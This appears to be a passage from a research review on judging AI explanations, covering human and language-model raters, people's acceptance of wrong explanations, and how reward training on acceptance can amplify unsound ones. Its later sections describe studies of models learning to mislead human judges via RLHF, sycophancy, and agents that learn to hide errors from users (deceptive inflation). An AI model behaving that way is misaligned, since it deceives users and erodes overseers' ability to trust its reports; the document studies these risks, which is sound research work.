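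Ratings can also mislead when researchers give in to the temptation to average several qualities into one score, because Schuff and colleagues found that different qualities can produce very different rankings. One question-answering system they studied came third on users' ratings of usability but last among the real systems on a measure of how well the answer and explanation fitted together. Seven real systems beat the dataset's own reference explanations on usability, although the reference came first on every automatic score. These usability figures are uncertain because only five people rated each system, and each gave a single usability rating after judging 25 questions.

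As an alternative, Schuff and colleagues sort systems into groups. A system belongs in the top group if every system that beats it on one quality is worse on another. On their human ratings, eight of the 15 systems were in the top group, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the correct supporting facts. The method avoids arbitrary weights, but it often doesn't show which system is better.

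Schuff and colleagues' objection to combined scores applies to a single acceptance judgement, because that judgement already combines several qualities. Researchers who want to improve a system therefore have to ask about each quality separately. The objection does not cover averaging several people's votes on the same question, which reduces noise.

### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people because a model can give a verdict in seconds. In Huang and colleagues' study, the trained raters took 30 hours and cost $450, while ChatGPT took two hours and cost $2. The rank correlations between ChatGPT's ratings and the trained raters' were between 0.50 and 0.85. These are well above the correlations that Schuff and colleagues collected for automatic scores, but the correlations they collected came from studies of other explanations.

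Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, concluded that language models cannot yet replace human judges. They asked 38 people and two models, GPT-4o and Mistral, to identify the species of an iris from its measurements, along with one of three things: feature scores explaining a classifier's prediction, a similar flower from the training data as an explanation, or no explanation. The people and models then rated the explanation on five qualities, including usefulness and trustworthiness. The people's ratings differed significantly between the three conditions, and so did each model's. But GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human ones on four of the five qualities for similar flowers, and on all five when there was no explanation.

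Their statistics also show a problem that better models may not solve. To match the 38 people, the researchers ran each model 38 times. They then compared how much ratings differed between kinds of explanation with how much they varied within each kind. The ratio of the first to the second was between 22 and 29 for people. It was above 5,000 for GPT-4o, because its answers hardly varied from run to run. Treating those runs as 38 raters makes a small difference look overwhelming, when the researchers had asked one rater the same question 38 times. Running the model more times would show how consistent its answers are, but not how far other readers would agree with them.

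GPT-4o also identified the flowers about equally well with or without an explanation, while people's accuracy depended on the explanation. Because GPT-4o didn't need the explanations, its ratings are a poor guide to whether they would help people who do.

Newer models have given mixed results. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five standard methods on eight qualities. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those of 48 people who judged explanations of predictions about whether telephone customers would leave. The correlation comes from one dataset, and the researchers do not treat the model's ratings as a direct substitute for human ones.

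GPT-5.4's ratings were much less convincing on faithfulness, where they hardly correlated with the results of a feature-removal test (−0.13). The prompt named the method that produced each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in these ratings. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been rating each method's reputation rather than the explanation itself. Researchers could check this by removing or swapping the names.

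Several smaller studies from 2026 suggest that results depend on the model and on which quality it judges. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) finds no significant correlation between any of three model judges and its user study. The highest correlation was 0.50 with a p-value of 0.10, which implies only about a dozen data points, so the study could have missed a real relationship. Two of the judges agreed closely about trustworthiness (0.86), but the third agreed with neither. A researcher using only the first two might have mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

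In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several models judged 24 explanations of software failures. The models were almost unanimous about whether an explanation gave the cause and helped a developer act on it, and the paper describes them as a reliable proxy for people on those points. People agreed less, and they never all agreed about whether an explanation was brief enough, so using only models as judges would have hidden this disagreement.

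*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) compares models' judgements with a legal expert's on 30 documents from the European Court of Human Rights. Several models reached fair agreement with the expert, but the intervals were too wide for these results to be reliable. The expert's judgements were stable, while the models often disagreed with each other about the same document.

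The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. Arunkumar had three models judge explanations of why a rule system had refused a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too much money and also owns a suitable home, either of which rules it out. An explanation that mentions only the money is true, but a family that acts on it will be refused again.

When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations highly. These ratings barely separated explanations that gave a real reason for the refusal from those that did not, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked whether changing the facts in the explanation would get the request approved, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

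The order of the questions also mattered. When Luna rated overall quality right after answering the question about the outcome, the ratings predicted whether the advice could work with a score of 0.94. When Luna rated quality alone, the score was 0.89. Arunkumar could measure this because a program can check which changes would reverse each refusal. Most explanations can't be checked this way, so researchers who want a model to predict people's votes, or to simulate their decisions during training, first have to compare its answers with those of real people asked the same question.

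## Whether people accept explanations that are wrong

A perfectly reliable acceptance rate can still favour the wrong system, because raters may accept unsound explanations as well as sound ones. Suppose raters accept 90 per cent of the sound explanations from each of two systems. System A's explanations are sound 60 per cent of the time, and raters accept 60 per cent of its unsound ones. System B's explanations are sound only 50 per cent of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, and raters accept 80 per cent of its unsound ones. Overall, raters accept 85 per cent of System B's explanations and 78 per cent of System A's, even though System A's are sound more often.

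| Out of 100 explanations | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 50 |
| Sound and accepted | 54 | 45 |
| Unsound and accepted | 24 | 40 |
| All accepted | 78 | 85 |

System B scores seven points higher than System A even though fewer of its explanations are sound. Collecting more votes would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking. Showing users only the accepted explanations would not solve the problem either, because 47 per cent of B's would be unsound, compared with 31 per cent of A's.

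The acceptance rate is qa + (1 − q)b, where q is the share of explanations that are sound, and a and b are the shares of sound and unsound explanations, respectively, that raters accept. If a and b are the same for both systems, the better system still scores higher as long as a is larger than b, but its lead shrinks. With b at 0.6 for both, A's ten-point lead in soundness would become a three-point lead in acceptance, which a study with a few hundred votes could easily miss. Even a small difference in b between the systems can reverse the ranking. In the example, B overtakes A once raters accept more than 66 per cent of B's unsound explanations, compared with 60 per cent of A's.

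The useful evidence is therefore about how far b falls below a and whether b varies between systems. Experiments rarely measure either directly. Most measure how satisfied people are with an explanation or whether they adopt the answer it supports, and both measures only approximate an acceptance judgement.

### Explanations with no content

Some explanations are true but tell the reader nothing. For example, a bank could tell a refused applicant that it turned her down because her application did not meet its requirements. Researchers call such explanations placebic. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) traces the idea to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept a less informative excuse when the inconvenience to them was small. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a system that recommended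 healthy choices. The placebic explanations increased users' trust in the system, as real ones did.

Later results are less consistent. Shymanski and colleagues describe one study in which people agreed with an AI classifier more often when given placebic explanations than when given none. In another study they describe, placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human.

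In one experiment, 189 people chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. One group also got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another got a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. A third group got no explanations. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

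In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. Placebic explanations helped no more than having none, yet the two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

This is weaker evidence about acceptance than it seems, because only one of the three statements behind the satisfaction score mentioned the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent. Participants rated the useful explanations about 0.3 standard deviations higher for helping them understand, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. Raters who have to judge the explanation itself may well notice that it is empty, since new information counted for more than any other quality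 in the *ACORN* ratings.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Fluent, detailed arguments for wrong answers are a more common problem with language models than empty explanations, which are rare. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to such arguments. In the study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was right half the time. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct.

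| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right (%) | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong (%) | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was right (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

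Participants rated whether Theta's response offered "good justification for its answer", which is the closest measure in these experiments to an acceptance judgement. When the response included an explanation but no sources, they rated it 5.52 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. If acceptance judgements followed the same pattern, a would equal b and the acceptance rate would contain no information about soundness.

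However, Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each one correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more natural. This is why people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, even when it gave no reasons. On easier questions, the two ratings would probably have been further apart.

The explanations also raised average accuracy slightly, from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent, because agreement rose by 11 points when Theta was right and by only 4.6 points when it was wrong. But Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so people may simply have agreed more often with anything that came with reasons.

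*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Explanations significantly improved an overall measure of how well people relied on AI advice, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. An overall score can improve because people follow good advice more often, even if they get no better at spotting bad advice.

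### Why people's own explanations favour the truth

Explanations that people give each other seem to work better. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) paid people to answer 15 questions about personal finance and record their reasons, and collected more than 6,900 recordings. Other people answered the same questions, learned what one of the speakers had chosen, and sometimes heard the recording too. They could then change their own answers.

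When the listener was wrong and the speaker was right, hearing the explanation raised the listener's chance of switching to the right answer from 42.8 to 55.8 per cent. When the listener was right and the speaker was wrong, the explanation made almost no difference. Listeners switched to the wrong answer 23.1 per cent of the time without it and 22.9 per cent with it.

Graeber and colleagues calculate that about 60 per cent of the difference in switching comes from what they call richness, meaning how detailed, well organized and comprehensive an explanation is. Speakers who were right gave richer explanations. They also gave better arguments, but by the same calculation the quality of the arguments accounts for at most a quarter of the difference. When the speaker was right and the listener wrong, 55.8 per cent of the explanations contained a sound argument and 10.5 per cent a fallacious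 one. When the speaker was wrong and the listener right, 4.7 per cent contained a sound argument and 51.0 per cent a fallacious one.

This cue is useful only when people who are right have more to say than people who are wrong. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link may weaken or reverse when speakers want to persuade, citing conspiracy theories, whose explanations can be very rich. The speakers in their study had no such motive, because they were more likely to earn a bonus if the listener got the answer right.

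A language model can write equally rich explanations for right and wrong answers. ChatGPT wrote a tidy paragraph for each of Theta's answers, which may be why Kim and colleagues' participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers alike. If so, people in both experiments judged explanations in much the same way, but the cue worked better in one experiment than in the other. Differences in richness could also make b differ between two AI systems, because a system that writes richer text would have more of its mistakes accepted, even if it made more of them.

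Specific bad arguments can be persuasive too. In one question, Graeber and colleagues asked whether actively managed funds earn more, after costs, than passive ones. The most common argument for the wrong answer was that active funds can react quickly to the market. Hearing it made listeners more than 20 percentage points more likely to abandon the right answer.

### More detail, more persuasion

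If richer explanations persuade people whether or not they are true, a long explanation of a wrong answer should mislead more people than a short one. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, found a pattern that fits this. In their study, 124 people each classified three short news extracts as left, centre or right, saw a label from GPT-4o with an explanation, and could then classify the extracts again. Half the participants saw one-sentence explanations, and the other half saw explanations with three points.

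People changed 7.5 per cent of their classifications after a brief explanation and 19.9 per cent after a detailed one. When they at first disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its label in 10 of 68 cases after a brief explanation and in 32 of 76 after a detailed one. The researchers compared all the answers with a reference label, the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to each publisher. The share of people who matched the reference rose from 68 to 76 per cent when GPT-4o's label also matched it, and fell from 26 to 18 per cent when GPT-4o's label differed. People's confidence rose by almost the same amount in both cases, 0.46 and 0.45 points on a seven-point scale.

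Two trained researchers who labelled the same extracts matched the reference labels only 90 and 82 per cent of the time, so some participants who moved away from the reference may have moved to a defensible answer. Wang and colleagues didn't show anyone a label without an explanation, so part of the shift may have come from the label alone.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, found that people were misled more when an AI system explained its wrong verdict on a news headline than when it gave the verdict alone. The 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise each rating after the system had called the statement true or false. About half also saw an explanation by GPT-3. When the system called a false headline true, the verdict alone raised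 belief by 0.71 points, and the explanation added another 0.32. When it called a true headline false, the verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The researchers generated several explanations for each headline and kept the most relevant and least repetitive, so the figures describe well-chosen false explanations rather than typical ones. Their results for trivia questions need more caution. In one example in the paper, they class the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

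### Arguments about common sense

People might resist bad arguments better on subjects where they have plenty of experience. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested this with questions about everyday life, half of them from CommonsenseQA. For each question, they had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against the right answer, and do the same for one wrong answer. After reading one or both of the arguments about an answer, participants rated how likely it was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings for the CommonsenseQA questions.

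| What people read with the answer | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| An argument for it | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| An argument against it | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both arguments | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more likely, as one would expect, but they also made right answers seem less likely. Together, these changes cut the gap between the two almost in half. On the other half of the questions, which came from a dataset about social situations, the gap fell from about 1.8 points to 1.0. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when somebody argues for it. If so, people could accept fewer of a system's answers when it explains ones that needed no explanation.

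The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants. If the new participants were less careful, their ratings could have been closer to the middle of the scale, which would also narrow the gap between right and wrong answers. But arguments against wrong answers pushed their ratings further from the middle, so carelessness cannot explain everything. Although the arguments weakened people's judgement considerably, they still rated the right answer about a point higher than the wrong one when each came with an argument in its favour.

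### When readers catch the mistake

People do reject some bad explanations, most clearly when the mistake is visible in the explanation itself. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with Theta's wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it didn't. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, some of this difference may come from the questions. The contradictory explanations still got an average rating of 5.13 out of 7.

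People can easily check an explanation when the evidence is short and close at hand, as with the misread price in *VariErr NLI*. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, one participant believed ChatGPT's answer to an arithmetic problem about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

Links to sources also helped in the larger experiment. They reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent when there was no explanation, but only from 82.8 to 76.9 per cent when there was one. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links and ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they still got most answers wrong, although the sources were generally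 accurate.

Faulty logic also makes some people less likely to accept an explanation. Danry and colleagues found that belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the system's verdict. They found no such protection when the system called true headlines false.

Readers may also be able to check whether an explanation is true but not whether it matters. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed people short texts with explanations that pointed out features to look for, and asked whether a person or an AI model had written each text. Anyone can see whether a text has a given feature, but few people know whether that feature is typical of AI writing. Participants were right 51.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

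People seem to be partly able to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had first chosen wrongly switched to the AI system's correct suggestion about half the time, while people who had first chosen correctly switched to a wrong suggestion about a third of the time. This ability also depends on people paying attention. In the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, the participants who liked and trusted the system most were the worst at handling its mistakes.

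### What expertise changes

A cardiologist will probably spot a false claim about the heart that a patient would accept. Research on AI advice partly supports this. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to rely too much on AI systems because they are less able to judge whether the output is correct. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a finding by Jussupow and colleagues that wrong advice misled novices more easily, while experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

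The finding about radiologists matters because an expert who rejects more of everything is not a better judge of explanations. Suppose lay raters accept 90 per cent of sound explanations and 80 per cent of unsound ones, while experts accept 60 and 50 per cent. If one AI system's explanations are sound 10 percentage points more often than another's, both groups will accept them only one point more often. Experts are more useful as raters only if the gap between their acceptance rates for sound and unsound explanations is wider, and experiments on following advice don't measure that gap.

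In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the subject of a false headline were more likely to believe it after reading a false explanation. The researchers did not test knowledge objectively, so these people may have been overconfident rather than well informed. Researchers who want expert raters should therefore test raters' knowledge instead of relying on self-ratings.

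Experts may also be the wrong people to ask. A bank that wants to know whether refused applicants understand its explanations has to ask the applicants, but they would have trouble noticing that an explanation is false. The bank could ask a credit specialist whether the explanation is sound, ask the applicants whether it is clear, and report the two results separately.

### Estimating soundness from acceptance

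Researchers could correct an acceptance rate if they knew a and b. They would mix in some explanations that they already knew to be sound or unsound, see how many of each kind raters accept, and then calculate the share of sound explanations as

q = (acceptance rate − b) ÷ (a − b)

For system A this gives (0.78 − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.60, and for system B it gives (0.85 − 0.80) ÷ (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.50, which restores the correct order. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

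The corrected estimate is less precise when people accept unsound explanations easily, because dividing by a − b magnifies the margin of error. With 200 independent votes, the standard error of B's acceptance rate is about 2.5 points, but the standard error of its estimated soundness is 25 points. For A, the figures are 2.9 and 9.8 points. These calculations treat a and b as known exactly, so the real uncertainty would be larger. If a equals b, the formula divides by zero, and no number of votes can produce an estimate.

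The planted explanations also have to resemble the system's own mistakes. Crude errors would make b look low and hide what makes system B misleading. Someone therefore has to collect real explanations from each system and establish which are sound without relying on whether people accept them. Even careful researchers can misjudge this, as the black-box example shows.

The experiments described here cannot provide these values. Except for Danry and colleagues' analysis of logic, they compare right answers with wrong ones, but an explanation of a right answer can also be unsound. Wiegreffe and colleagues told their raters the correct answer, so a good argument could not persuade them of a wrong one, but they could still accept a false reason for the right one. None of the experiments compared b for two AI systems that differ in how convincingly they write. Most of the explanations came from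 GPT-3 and GPT-4o. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes but justify them more convincingly, which would lower the number of unsound explanations but raise the share of them that people accept.

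## What a model learns when acceptance is the reward

A filter trained on acceptance judgements can only choose among explanations a model has already written. Developers can also use the judgements as a reward, which changes what the model writes. If raters accept some unsound explanations, the model can learn to produce more of the kind they accept.

### From votes to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Asking people to judge every output during training would cost too much, so the developer collects judgements of some of the model's outputs and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge new ones. The first model then generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

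A simple reward for acceptance judgements is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. If a fraction *a* of raters accept an explanation, its average reward is *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1. The average is 1 if everyone accepts the explanation, 0 if half do, and −1 if nobody does.

A model that pursued this reward alone might lose qualities that the votes don't cover, such as grammatical writing. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

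average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the known solution to this problem:

new probability of an output = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows which way training shifts the probabilities.

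Most RLHF methods need people to choose between two outputs. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to learn from yes-or-no labels instead. It is named after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO needs no separate reward model. It measures how much more likely each output has become since training began and compares that with a reference point based on how far the model has drifted overall. Training then pushes accepted outputs above the reference point and rejected ones below it.

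KTO matched or beat DPO, a leading method that uses side-by-side choices, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could do so with up to 90 per cent fewer examples of good outputs. A cruder method that used rewards of +1 and −1 did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Developers can therefore train a model on yes-or-no verdicts without asking anyone to compare two outputs. The tests covered general tasks such as mathematics and conversation, often with GPT-4 as the judge, so they don't show whether explanations became sounder.

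Acceptance is a convenient reward for companies because the free feedback they get from users is mostly thumbs up or thumbs down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies the effects of repeatedly retraining a model on such feedback with a version of the training method KTO. It attributes the resulting manipulation of users to the imperfect feedback and predicts that other training methods would have the same problem.

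### How training magnifies a small difference

Suppose a model gives sound and unsound explanations equally often. Raters accept the sound explanation 70 per cent of the time and the unsound one 80 per cent of the time, so the explanations receive rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Training multiplies the odds of the unsound explanation by exp(0.2 ÷ β). If β is 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.22, and the model gives the unsound explanation 55 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, they rise by a factor of 7.39, and it does so 88 per cent of the time.

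| Percentage | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that are unsound | 50 | 55 | 88 |
| Acceptance rate | 75.0 | 75.5 | 78.8 |

With β at 0.1, the acceptance rate rises by less than four points while the share of sound explanations falls from 50 to 12 per cent. A developer who looked only at acceptance would think the model had improved slightly.

By the same formula, training increases the share of sound explanations when raters accept them more often than unsound ones. If raters accepted the sound explanation 90 per cent of the time and the unsound one 60 per cent, training with β at 0.1 would make 99.8 per cent of the explanations sound.

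Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They focus mainly on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the proof covers any unwanted behaviour. Under the ideal solution, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward ÷ β) is higher for outputs that show it than for outputs that don't.

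That average can differ greatly from the average reward. Suppose half of a model's explanations are sound, and raters accept 80 per cent of those. Another 45 per cent are unsound and clumsy, and raters accept half of them. The last 5 per cent are unsound but brilliantly written, and raters accept 95 per cent of them. Raters therefore accept sound explanations much more often than unsound ones overall. With β at 1, training raises the share of sound explanations from 50 to 61 per cent. With β at 0.1, it lowers the share to 33 per cent, because the brilliantly written ones become much more common. A developer could therefore see explanations improve with light training and then get worse as the same training continues.

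The effect of training also depends on the starting model. If the model wrote the unsound explanation from the first example only 1 per cent of the time, training with β at 0.1 would raise that to about 7 per cent instead of 88. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify when a model hardly ever gives in to the user's false belief.

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest correction that would stop the unwanted behaviour from increasing. In the first example, this means subtracting 0.2 from the reward of every unsound explanation, which makes the two rewards equal. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect unsound explanations during training, and a developer who had one would have much less need for votes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction.

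### What the method does well

People often recognize a good explanation without being able to say what makes it good. A bank would struggle to write rules for how much detail a refused applicant wants, or which tone she would find respectful. It doesn't need those rules if the model's reward is based on applicants' votes. If applicants consistently accept some explanations and reject others, the model can learn the difference even if nobody at the bank can describe it.

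Training can also help when a filter has no good explanation to choose from. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, nearly half of the language-inference items had no unanimously accepted candidate, and training might have led GPT-3 to write better ones.

Penalising rejections is especially effective at removing explanations that people plainly find bad. Suppose raters accept a garbled explanation only 5 per cent of the time, which gives it an average reward of −0.9. Training with β at 0.1 then reduces its odds relative to an explanation with a 70 per cent acceptance rate by a factor of more than 400,000. Raters are usually right to reject text that is garbled, irrelevant or obviously self-contradictory, so training a model to avoid such text carries little risk.

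The risk comes after the obvious failures are gone. The remaining explanations differ in ways that are harder to judge, so raters' mistakes account for more of the difference in reward. Experiments on whether people accept wrong explanations suggest these mistakes can be large.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes more convincing to real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

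For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For the programming task, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This was meant to imitate people, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests. The reward matched people's judgements fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements.

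The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and were paid more for correct judgements. The table shows percentages before and after training, except in the first row.

| | Answers, specialized reward model | Answers, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
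| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last row approximates how often raters accept unsound explanations, before and after acceptance became the reward. It covers only questions the model got wrong both times, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

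After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which people noticed easily. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read and often passed all the tests that people wrote for them. People spent about as much time judging the trained model's outputs as the original model's, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

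When Wen and colleagues instead used actual correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests the problem was the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the experiment's set-up made the question-answering model almost certain to learn persuasion. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their trained models answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

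They trace this to two faults. The reward models were given the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether the argument was true. The model in training received only roughly the first 482 tokens of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that about 87 per cent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. When the model could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognize it, training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

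Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent. Their appendix describes a rise from 36 to 70 per cent during training, so the exact size of the gain is unclear, but both sets of figures show a large rise.

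They also ran a version with the newer model and prompts but the old restrictions on the passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full passage had helped. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the model no longer met their definition of reward hacking, or gaining reward without doing what the developer wanted. This undercuts their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The hacking disappeared while the text was still missing, so the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. Their definition is also narrow, because it excludes a model that gains approval while its accuracy stays at chance, even though that model has learned to please people without learning to be right.

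Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. People with little time cannot check a long passage either, and the judges in the earlier study that supplied the data had not seen the whole story. They also said they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that developers with less computing power often have to shorten texts.

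The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model. Even before training, Wen and colleagues' judges were wrong about 40 per cent of the time on a choice between two options, so three minutes with the passage had not helped them much. The reply is less convincing about the model in training, because raters' lack of time is a good reason to use a poor reward but not to hide the evidence from the model that has to answer. The original paper also mentioned neither restriction, although it presented the experiment as a test of standard training.

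The experiment still shows that when a reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can produce mistakes that deceive people who had no part in the training. It no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF usually does this, and it probably exaggerates the effect on question answering. The programming result is less in doubt. The set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training. They also did not repeat the human judgements, so nobody knows whether their more accurate model's arguments would mislead people when it was wrong.

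Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that the incentive matters less when the model can find the right answer and the reward model has access to the evidence for it. A developer can often arrange both conditions for explanations of the answer.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

When an explanation is about the model itself, the developer cannot solve the problem by showing raters a longer text, because the evidence is inside the model. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that a reward model, like a human rater, has access only to the generated text, so a convincing invention can earn as much reward as a true account of the model's reasons.

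Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their theory, the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the result by how good it seems given that belief. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the user judges its work from a log. Suppose, using invented figures, that the installation works half the time and success is worth 2 to the user. A failure is worth −1 if the error message is visible and −1.2 if it is hidden, because the fault is then harder to find. An agent that shows its errors is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth 0.4.

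If the log doesn't mention the software, the user can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried to install it. Not trying would be worth 0. If the user thinks both are equally likely, such a log seems to be worth −0.6, which is better than a visible error. The agent that hides errors then appears to be worth 0.7 and the honest one 0.5, so training on the user's judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. Training would favour honesty only if the user were more than 83 per cent sure that the omission meant a hidden error.

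Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better because the rater overestimates its results more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent spends too much effort proving that it did well. For example, it might fill the log with details the user would rather not read, because the user would otherwise suspect it had skipped a step. They compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting with an adviser on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

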